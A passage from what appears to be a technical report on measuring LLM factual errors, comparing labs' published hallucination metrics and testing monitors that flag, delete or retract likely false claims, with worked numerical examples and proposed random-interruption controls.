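Combining methods looks more promising. On trivia, the best single method scored 0.77 for GPT-4o-mini, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Putting all 19 scores on a common scale and averaging them raised the result to 0.83. Bakman and colleagues didn't test combinations on long answers.

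### What the large laboratories publish

OpenAI tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. It reports how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose conversations with flagged errors.

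Picking conversations for an earlier model's mistakes also biases the comparison, because that model did unusually badly on them and a new model of equal quality would seem to improve on it. The any-error rate also depends on length, since a shorter response has fewer chances to contain an error.

The news site Aigazine, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that 0.8% of claims by an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.8% per claim would put at least one error in 38% of 60-claim answers. The two figures are consistent only if most responses were short, the errors clustered, or many errors weren't major.

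Anthropic's published results tend to cover questions answered from memory. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score. The card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview has separate tests for factual hallucinations, factual hallucinations in several languages, and questions with false premises. A model's scores for recalling facts and for holding back when it doesn't know can differ widely. According to the news article *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know.

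None of these published measures covers correction during an answer. OpenAI's any-error rate is the same whether a model retracts a mistake two sentences later or builds on it. Adding this distinction would take little extra work, because the grader already reads the whole response. The grader would also need to record which false claims the response later retracts and which true claims it wrongly retracts.

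### Checks before deployment

A monitor's threshold may not suit new subjects. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the real share on trivia questions was from the target. For a classifier on Llama's activations, the average gap was 4.6 percentage points after tuning on similar questions and 14.2 after tuning on school maths. The gap for semantic entropy grew less, from 3.5 to 7.3 points. The activation classifier's gap was only 2.9 points after tuning on a different collection of factual questions, so the kind of task seems to matter more than the exact source. In the 60-claim example, a 14-point drop in recall would lower deletion's total from 34 to about 29.

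A new model needs a new test even if the monitor works equally well on it, because an upgrade can turn a useful retraction system into a slightly harmful one. Suppose an upgrade reduces the false claims from 9 to 2. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the monitor now catches 1.1 false claims and flags 1.1 true ones. Deleting all the flagged claims gains 3.3 points, compared with 19 before. Retracting them loses 0.3 points when 42% of the responses to real errors fail.

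Longer answers produce more false alarms. Doubling the example to 120 claims, with the same error rate, gives 12 flags instead of 6. A rule that ends the answer at the first flag still stops after about eight claims, so the reader gets 7% of the answer instead of 13%. The result may be worse if later claims are less reliable. The tester also has to check that the grader still reads the whole text.

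Finally, a test needs a control that interrupts equally often but at random places. Deleting six random claims from the example lowers its total from 15 to 13.5, so nearly all of deletion's gain comes from the monitor. For rules that end the answer, the control can reveal a misleading gain. If all nine errors fall in the last 15 claims, ending at the first of six random marks leaves about eight claims and raises precision from 85% to nearly 100%, although the marks contain no information about errors. Given Prasad and colleagues' results, the control for retraction should insert equally long corrections after random claims. If errors in the later text fall as much as they do with the real monitor, better detection would add little to that part of the gain.
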